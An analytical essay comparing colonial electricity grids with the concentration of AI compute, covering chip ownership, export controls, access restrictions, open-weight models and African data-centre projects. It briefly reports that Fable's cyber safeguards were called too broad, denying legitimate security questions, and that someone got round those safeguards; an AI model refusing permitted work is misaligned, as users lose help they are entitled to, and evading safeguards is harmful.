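In the colonial grids, few people owned the electricity supply and few could use it. Ownership of frontier AI infrastructure is also concentrated, but many people can use it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips, serves about a billion people. Owners can cut users off, but so can governments, which license chip sales, and developers, which choose the countries and customers they serve.

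### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to the company that holds it, even if another company uses it. Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch counts them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. A newer chip that does 2.3 times as many basic operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s. The unit does not measure memory or how fast chips pass data to one another, so it suits broad comparisons better than close ones.

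The five large owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose joint share was 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three-quarters of Google's total comes from chips it designed, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia.

Some leading AI developers own very little of the infrastructure they use. The figures below are median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

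| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the 17 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the whole world. Much of the rest runs advertising and video recommendations for Google and Meta, or serves other customers of the cloud companies.

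OpenAI and Anthropic depend on suppliers, some of which are also their rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also sells Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 SpaceX also began renting out some of its data centres, and Anthropic became one of its customers. Marciniak (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that one company can now be the supplier, investor and competitor of the same customer. A firm in that position can reserve scarce chips for itself, or build its own model into software that people already use.

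Long contracts give the developers some protection. Fortune reported in November 2026 that a securities filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equalled about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. They give suppliers a steady load, as the minimum consumption in the Palestine Electric Corporation's contracts did. They also make the suppliers dependent on Anthropic, since a company that has built data centres on this scale for one customer would struggle to find another.

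### What it costs to stay in the race

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The figure covers all their buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centres this year.

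Even companies with enough money cannot always get chips on time. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes chip production as the limit on how fast anyone can build AI infrastructure, because new chip factories take years to complete.

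The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A buyer who kept ordering the same amount of computing power would therefore see its share of new capacity halve about every nine months. This growth shuts out most newcomers, but an owner who stops buying also soon loses its lead, because chips sold two years ago are a small part of today's total.

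Fewer companies make AI chips than own them. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Google may design its own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia, but it still depends on TSMC's factories.

### The United States, China and everyone else

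About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The same article puts China's share at about 18 per cent by number of chips. On those figures, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

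Individual sites show the same gap. The Chinese company Huawei runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site doubled in size between May and August 2026, to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, but in November Epoch put its capacity at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts and, on Epoch's figures, do less than half as much computing per megawatt as those at Colossus 2, so electricity is not what holds the site back.

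Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

Chinese developers have done much better with models than these figures suggest. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some developers are also moving to Chinese chips. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek already ran a substantial part of its live traffic on Huawei's newest chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips (Tech Buzz China, *The DeepSeek Leak and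 China's AI Hardware Claims*).

The chip shortage probably hurts Chinese companies more when they try to sell AI than when they train it. A company can devote a limited stock of chips to one large training run for a few months, but it needs more chips for every additional customer. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and a smaller market for paid software must explain part of that difference.

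Few other countries have much compute. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for more than 90 per cent of the leading firms' planned capacity. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East share most of the remainder.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins, maps the part of this compute that anyone can rent. It records which chips the largest cloud companies list at each of their locations. Countries with chips fit for training are called the Compute North, countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models the Compute South, and countries with neither kind Compute Deserts. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that a later count by the Oxford team had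 found AI data centres of this kind in only a little over thirty countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of them.

A government can inspect, tax or close a data centre on its own soil. But if a foreign company owns the centre, it can usually cut off customers remotely, and its home government can order it to do so. A country may therefore host plenty of compute but have limited control over it.

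### Export controls

The American government has the most far-reaching power to cut others off. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that the rules allowed, but in April 2025 officials told the company that one of these, the H20, now needed a licence too. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly on chips it could no longer sell.

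The US government reversed that decision within months, then went further. *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG, gives 8 December 2025 as the date the government agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful chip of Nvidia's previous generation. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying the H20, citing security. China's exclusion was therefore partly its own choice, as Nablus's had been.

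American analysts disagree about whether to sell H200s to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP, a think tank in Washington, adds that chip factories are full, so each H200 uses capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer. Nvidia replies that a ban gives Huawei a protected market and teaches Chinese programmers to work without Nvidia's software. Epoch's forecast of Huawei's output suggests that this danger is some years away, but if Huawei catches up, the United States will lose much of its power to cut China off from advanced chips.

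Smuggled chips also reach China despite export controls. Epoch AI tracked them through diversions from legitimate supply chains and through resale markets, and the two sets of results largely overlapped. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms can also rent computers in other countries.

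In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended American limits on advanced AI chips far beyond China, to countries with most of the world's population. Officials mainly feared that chips would reach China through other countries. Under the rule, about eighteen close allies could buy freely, while countries such as China and Russia could buy almost nothing. Most others, including India, Kenya and South Africa, faced a cap on how many advanced chips they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

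Some buyers still need individual permission from the US government. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security conditions. G42 has plenty of money and cheap energy, but it could not build on that scale without a licence.

### Regional limits and cloud contracts

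OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell access to their models only in the countries on a published list, and none of the lists includes mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from China and other places not on its list, including requests from developers who had been getting through. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from countries not on its list, wherever the company operates. It said such firms might have to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services.

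Local law can also keep a product out of a country. Google launched its chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in about 180 countries in May 2023 but delayed its European Union launch until July after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for most of April 2023 because of an order from their data protection authority. China's government blocks ChatGPT, so users there would have trouble reaching it even if OpenAI allowed them to.

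Cloud companies can cut off customers who have broken no law in their own country. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the email and messaging accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner almost half owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the company. India did not recognise those sanctions, and Nayara had paid for the service. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the accounts within about a week. Microsoft also sells AI under similar contracts.

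In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data and planned to take it to Amazon. A large customer can survive being cut off if it has another supplier, and there are three big American cloud companies, which makes this easier. But that would not help a customer if the American government told all three to drop it.

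Commercial rivalry is another motive for restricting access. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. Windsurf kept some access at a higher cost through companies that resold the models, and offered its users a Google model in the meantime.

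### Who can use frontier AI

Consumer use has spread much faster than ownership. OpenAI's billion or so users are about one in eight people in the world. In 2025 it used roughly half its compute to serve them and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. This expansion allowed OpenAI to keep offering a free service to people who would never pay.

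People in rich countries still use AI more. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the Global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14 per cent in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 64 per cent, although it needs an American licence to import chips. The United States, which owns most of the compute, was at 28 per cent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* gives Spain and Chile as similar examples of economies that may adopt AI widely without controlling the infrastructure it runs on.

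Claude use is more uneven across countries than ChatGPT use, partly because Claude sells largely to programmers and businesses. In September 2025 Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

Microsoft estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The app is free, and its Chinese developer faces American limits on chips. A person who cannot get or afford an American model may well be able to use a Chinese one. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which makes it harder for any one government or company to exclude people.

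Price keeps many people on the free versions. OpenAI introduced its paid plan in 2023 at $20 a month, which is more than a tenth of the average income in Kenya and about 0.3 per cent in the United States. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and in November it began offering that plan free for a year. Developers want Indian users in order to build up demand early, much as Calcutta's supply company wanted fans in middle-class homes. Indian users have no assurance that the offer will continue.

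Language can also change the price, because developers who charge by the token, a small piece of text, charge more for languages that their software splits into more tokens. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could need up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. If an English page takes 1,000 tokens and its translation takes 3,000, the translation costs three times as much to process and takes up three times as much of the model's working memory. OpenAI narrowed this gap in 2024 by changing how it splits text, which cut the tokens needed for a sample of Hindi by a factor of 2.9 and of Gujarati by 4.4. Models also tend to do worse in languages with little written material to learn from, and reducing the number of tokens does not solve that.

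Scientists outside the big companies find it hard to do research on frontier models. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. Marciniak cites Ahmed and Wahed's analysis of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities lost it. The Center for a New American Security warns that rising chip prices may now push out more researchers. Governments are trying to offset this with public compute schemes.

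About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. These people, who include most of the 655 million without electricity, cannot use any of these services, so the old gaps in the grid also keep people from using AI.

### Models that only selected partners can use

Developers sometimes keep their strongest models from the public for safety reasons. OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

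In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. Instead, Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix the flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

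There was good reason to delay an open release, which would have given criminals the model at the same time as the engineers trying to stop them. Repairs to widely used software also protect people who never had the model. But Anthropic chose the partners, and the main ones were American. A bank in Nairobi could install the repairs that others made but could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws. If developers restrict more of their strongest models, this safety measure could create a lasting gap between those with access and everyone else, even if nobody intends it.

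### South Africa

South Africa has more AI infrastructure than almost any other country in Africa. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run cloud data centres there. In March the African technology group Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced it was launching an "AI factory", a data centre with Nvidia chips for training and running models. The company promised that African firms would be able to compute locally, that their data would stay on the continent, and that developers could build models for local languages.

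An African-owned data centre on African soil would give South Africa more control than a foreign cloud does. A South African court could settle disputes over the service, and a foreign company could not simply switch off a university's account. But Cassava still has to buy its chips from Nvidia, and the United States could limit future sales, as the withdrawn rule of January 2025 would have done. Without new chips, the data centre would keep working, but its customers' rivals would move on to better ones.

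Cassava said in 2025 that it would begin with about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, their combined computing power would be about half a per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. This would be enough to adapt existing models to isiZulu or Swahili and run them for businesses, but far too little to train a frontier model.

The electricity is more contentious than the chips. Teraco, a large data-centre operator, is building a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State to supply its sites in Johannesburg and Cape Town, according to Africa Is a Country. It will pay to send the power over the national network, an arrangement known as wheeling. Averaged over day and night, such a plant might produce about 40 megawatts, a third of its peak. Servers run all night, so after dark Teraco will still need other power stations and the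 public lines.

The private plant adds generation that the country needs and burns no coal. It also lets a company with good credit secure a cheap long-term supply, while households must take what the public utility provides. Whether households lose depends on the wheeling charge, the fee for carrying the plant's power over the public grid. Households may gain from the extra power if Teraco pays its full share of the lines and backup, but otherwise they will pay for part of its supply.

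In May 2026, community organisations in Cape Town challenged plans by Equinix, an American company, for two data centres there. They argued that the applications contained too little information about electricity, water, emissions and backup power. The sites together could need up to 160 megawatts, nearly as much as the computers at Horinger. Equinix rents space to many kinds of business, so most of that power might never be used for frontier AI.

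Communities elsewhere have raised similar objections. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the local aquifer, and Google then announced a new, air-cooled design. Starting in 2022, some housing developers in West London learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection, partly because data centres had taken up much of the spare capacity. Even a rich city with a mature grid could run into the same conflict as Cape Town.

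### Kenya

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya to provide cloud and AI services for East Africa. It was to run on geothermal power, which is available day and night. The companies spoke of eventually expanding it to 1 gigawatt, roughly two-fifths of Kenya's record electricity demand of about 2.4 gigawatts.

By May 2026 the talks had stalled because the companies wanted the Kenyan government to guarantee capacity payments. The government would pay for a fixed amount of capacity each year whether or not anyone used it, so it would bear the cost of idle chips if too few African customers came. Nablus had met a similar demand with its loan to the Palestine Electric Corporation.

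Kenya had reason to hesitate, because a guarantee could turn a private investment into public debt, and the government would have had little control over the service it was paying for. The project would also have depended on the US government, since G42 would have needed American chips. The companies had reason to be cautious too, because few businesses in the region yet buy computing on that scale. The two sides were still discussing how much power the project needed.

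In a survey published by the research firm DataReportal in July 2025, 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country surveyed. ChatGPT serves these users from data centres abroad, so they were not immediately affected when the Microsoft and G42 talks stalled. But if OpenAI withdrew, by choice or on the American government's orders, Kenya would have no large AI data centre of its own to fall back on.

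## Where the comparison between grids and AI holds and where it fails

Power stations and data centres are both huge and expensive, and Altman hopes AI will be sold by the meter, as electricity is. Resemblances like these prove little, because meters had nothing to do with why Bulawayo's council discouraged African customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" and "is the same length as" follow the same logical rules, so in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that is no reason to think lines of the same length are too.

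The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia describes, instead requires a clear connection between the shared features and the result in the familiar case. The new case must also have no difference that would break that connection. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid, but the comparison became unsound when they found that heat is not conserved.

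A comparison that fails this test can still teach something. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that some of the lessons came from differences between the two. But the argument about colonial grids predicts that control of AI infrastructure will have effects similar to colonial control of the grids, so it has to pass the test.

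The colonial histories suggest that five features helped exclude people: a legal monopoly, high fixed costs with falling unit costs, a supplier allied with one group, the refusal of willing customers, and a system that was hard to change once built. These features did the most harm to people who needed the service to make a living and had no other supplier.

### The features that produced exclusion

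No government has given an AI company anything like Rutenberg's exclusivity clause. A firm in Nairobi can legally train a model, or buy one from any developer willing to sell. But the US government has gained some power over the market. Tech Policy Press describes a de facto licensing regime in which officials use export controls to decide which American models the public may have, which only approved users may have, and which are banned. These controls limit who can buy from American developers, whereas the clause in Palestine stopped anyone else from selling. A customer turned away by Washington can still try a Chinese developer.

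A ban on Chinese open-weight models would resemble the Palestine monopoly much more closely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI, describes reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on these models. An association of 179 start-up founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to policymakers. There may be good security reasons for a ban, but it would also protect the companies whose models stayed on sale.

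Frontier AI resembles a grid in its high fixed costs, but the comparison is poor just behind the frontier, because the cost of matching an existing model falls in a way that the cost of a power line to Nablus never did. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At those rates, if the leading model costs $50 million to train, its successor three years later costs about $2 billion, but a developer can by then match the old model for a little over $2 million.

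How much this helps latecomers depends on what the newest models can do that older ones cannot. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sets out a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. Cheap open models would do most routine work, and the leading models would become a premium product. Salisbury's townships also had a lower grade of service, with enough current for lamps but not machines. Cheap AI would be far more useful than the townships' limited supply, but firms that could afford the best models might still pull ahead, as the farms with electric pumps did.

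The clearest case of a refusal came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national without a licence. The order applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

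The foreign customers could pay and the company wanted to serve them, so cost cannot explain the refusal. The refusal began to ease on 26 June, when the government let some trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 1 July Fable returned to users abroad with tighter safeguards. American customers had also lost the models, and everyone could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Africans in Bulawayo faced a much longer refusal and had no other public supplier.

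The order also shows that an AI company and its government can disagree about whom to serve. In 1940 a British official asked Rutenberg's company to connect Nablus, and it did not. In 2026 Anthropic wanted the customers, and the government stopped it from serving them. Fortune (2026) reported that when access returned, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. An AI company that sells worldwide loses money by refusing foreigners, so it has a reason to serve them. Bulawayo's council answered to white ratepayers and had no similar reason to serve others. But foreigners have no vote in the United States, and its government can overrule the company.

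AI also has something like the momentum that Meiton described in Palestine. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* adds that a system has become infrastructure when others organise their work around it and would struggle to replace it. Some businesses had probably reached that point by June. Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms that had built the withdrawn models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and that customers who bought access through cloud companies lost it at the same time.

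So far this cycle has carried the industry forward without securing any one developer's lead. Cutting people off can also drive them to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe, though an American ally, therefore built its own system, Galileo, and Russia and China invested in theirs. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. But a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips soon fall behind newer ones, so few countries could respond to being refused AI by building their own.

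### Delivery over the internet

A village with a phone signal needs no new line to receive AI. The cost of building lines gave electricity companies a commercial reason to ignore poor streets, but an AI provider only has to pay for the chip time that each answer uses. This difference greatly weakens the worry that whole populations will go without AI.

Many Africans are still offline. The Center for Global Development, which studies policy towards poor countries, suggests offering chatbots by text message, since 63 per cent of Africans owned a mobile phone in 2023 but only 37 per cent used the internet. A text message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet and 70 in scripts such as Amharic's, and slightly fewer when a phone joins several together. An answer of 800 characters would therefore take six messages in English and twelve in Amharic. At that length a farmer could ask about a crop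 disease, but a programmer could hardly use the service to write software.

Access to AI may also do little for people who lack the things that make it useful. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a hospital in Gabon where nurses keep the patient register by hand and sometimes lose whole histories. A chatbot cannot search records that exist only in a ledger. American farmers similarly needed loans for wiring and appliances as well as a power line. In *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* (2026), the writer Deena Mousa recalls that mobile phones reached African countries where fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline. Mousa doubts that AI will repeat this and expects poor countries to gain less than rich ones.

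AI has also spread much faster than electricity did, because it needs no wires of its own. Bombay's electricity company had about 65,000 customers thirty years after the city gave it the monopoly. ChatGPT reached about a billion people in under four years. The short gap between early and late users gives the early ones less time to build up an advantage. But the speed is bad for governments, because people may come to depend on a foreign service before anyone has made rules for it.

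Providing a service remotely also makes it easier to cut people off. An electricity company had poles, wires and often a power station in the territory it served. A hostile government could seize this equipment, and rebels could attack it. People in a country that uses a foreign model may have no part of the system within reach. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and said the same day that it was removing access for everyone.

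### Copying and distilling models

Unlike a power station, an open-weight model is something anyone can download, and the June order had no effect on copies people already held. This greatly weakens the worry, provided the copies are good enough to replace the models a supplier withdraws.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed models depend on the test. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag is four months, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. For cyberattack and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months, while Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's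 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference on a hard task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A hospital testing its own defences would get much less help from the open model.

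People who download a model also need somewhere to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and serving a country would take many more. A university or a ministry can buy a modest number of chips and keep using them whatever the maker later decides, so *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes too far in arguing that open weights leave the concentration of power intact if people have to run them on compute that a few companies own. But a government that wanted to serve millions of people would probably need American or Chinese chips, or rented foreign computers.

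The supply of new open models also depends on governments, particularly China's. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness but also for security and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The same month, officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

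In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and paid connections, but *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that officials would oversee the transfer of a model or its use on servers abroad. The rules would let foreigners depend on a Chinese service but give officials a say over the downloads that could make them independent of it. So far the downloads continue. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both developers have completed the registration for releasing models openly, and that a social media account linked to state television said companies could carry on selling abroad as usual.

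Distillation can narrow the gap even when the weights are secret. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small model from Meta on them for less than $100. The trained model followed simple instructions about as well as OpenAI's. Customers could not learn how to generate electricity by buying it, so colonial suppliers faced no such threat.

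*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the leading laboratories have already lost much of their advantage. Its main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 in 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, and OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If so, the low cost partly reflected work that OpenAI had paid for.

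Distillation works only while the imitating developer can query the stronger model. Suppliers forbid distillation in their terms and can close accounts they suspect of it, and OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly to make them harder to copy. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, outsiders had no outputs to train on. Distillation therefore limits a supplier's control much more if it sells its best model widely than if it keeps that model back. Imitators also still need their own compute.

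### Rival suppliers

A colonial town usually had one electricity supplier, while an AI user can choose among several American and Chinese companies. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, European and Asian customers began to look for less erratic suppliers after the June order. Companies that refuse people or charge too much lose customers, and that risk also restrains governments that want their own country's companies to lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order was the first American export control on a model rather than on chips, and argue that such controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

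However, competition gives little protection when one government has authority over all the suppliers, as with the three big American cloud companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have also accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. They also cite an index in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China.

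Customers are better off with two rival states as suppliers than with one, as long as neither state can make them choose. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. A country that does this gets the highest-quality service but loses some of the benefit of competition. Indian electricity buyers could sometimes switch from a British supplier to an Indian one, but the same colonial government ruled over both, so they too could choose a company but not the authority over it.

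### A product that its owner can shape

An electricity supplier can limit the current or cut it off, but cannot supply current that lights some books and not others. The owner of a closed model can decide which questions it will answer and what it will say about them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that electricity mainly amplified the power of people who already had some, while AI systems are "power-wielding entities in their own right". The difference between electricity and AI would remain even if all of that power belonged to the owner who sets the model's instructions.

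Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called Fable's safeguards too broad, which means that people with legitimate questions about computer security could not always get answers. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions and quickly corrected the problem, but one edit in the United States had changed what people all over the world read about South Africa.

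A provider can also learn far more about its customers than an electricity company could. A meter records how much current a household uses, whereas Anthropic stored the text of customers' exchanges with Fable for thirty days. It had a good reason, which was to detect people trying to get round the safeguards, but a government could demand the same records for other purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the centre of a network can both cut others off and watch what passes through it.

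This difference strengthens the worry about control, but the colonial grids provide no evidence for that worry. Anyone who fears that a few companies could influence what billions of people believe would learn more from the history of newspapers and broadcasting. Users can also compare several chatbots, and people who run an open model can retrain it to answer questions its maker wanted it to refuse.

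### A country that is well served but dependent

Imagine a country of ten million people who all use the same foreign model for a dollar a month. Doctors and teachers rely on it, and it works well in the national language. But nobody in the country can inspect, change or replace it.

These people are not excluded in the way that Africans in Bulawayo were. A family that has a good tutor and medical adviser at almost no cost has gained a great deal, whoever owns the service. Nearly all countries also depend on imports they cannot make themselves. Europeans had satellite navigation through GPS for years without controlling it, and even the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch machines.

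The case resembles the West Bank, where nearly everyone gained electricity but remained exposed to cuts over disputed debts. The imaginary country might never suffer a cut, but its government would have to consider the possibility whenever it quarrelled with the supplier's government. Mutual dependence usually softens this problem. The United States, for example, needs Taiwan's factories, and Taiwan needs American protection. But if each of the country's ten million people paid a dollar a month, a large AI company would receive $120 million a year, too little to fight its own government over.

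A country that cannot inspect a model cannot tell whether it gives worse medical advice in the country's language or slants its answers about a border dispute. Independent researchers could find some of this by testing the model, but they could not see how the owner had produced the answers. If the country cannot change the model, its teachers have to accept whatever the owner thinks suitable for children. Countries with large markets can sometimes bargain for changes, as Italy did when its regulator's order led OpenAI to change how it handled Italians' data. A small country could threaten to ban the service, but it would lose more from a ban than the company would.

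Whether users can replace a model matters most for exclusion. A user who can move to another model the same evening loses little when one supplier withdraws. If a country's hospitals have reorganised their work around a single model and have nothing else to run, the country could go from full access to none in a day. Its people are not excluded while the service continues, but they could be at any time, with no say in the decision. Outside observers could not see that risk in usage figures, because every citizen would count as connected.

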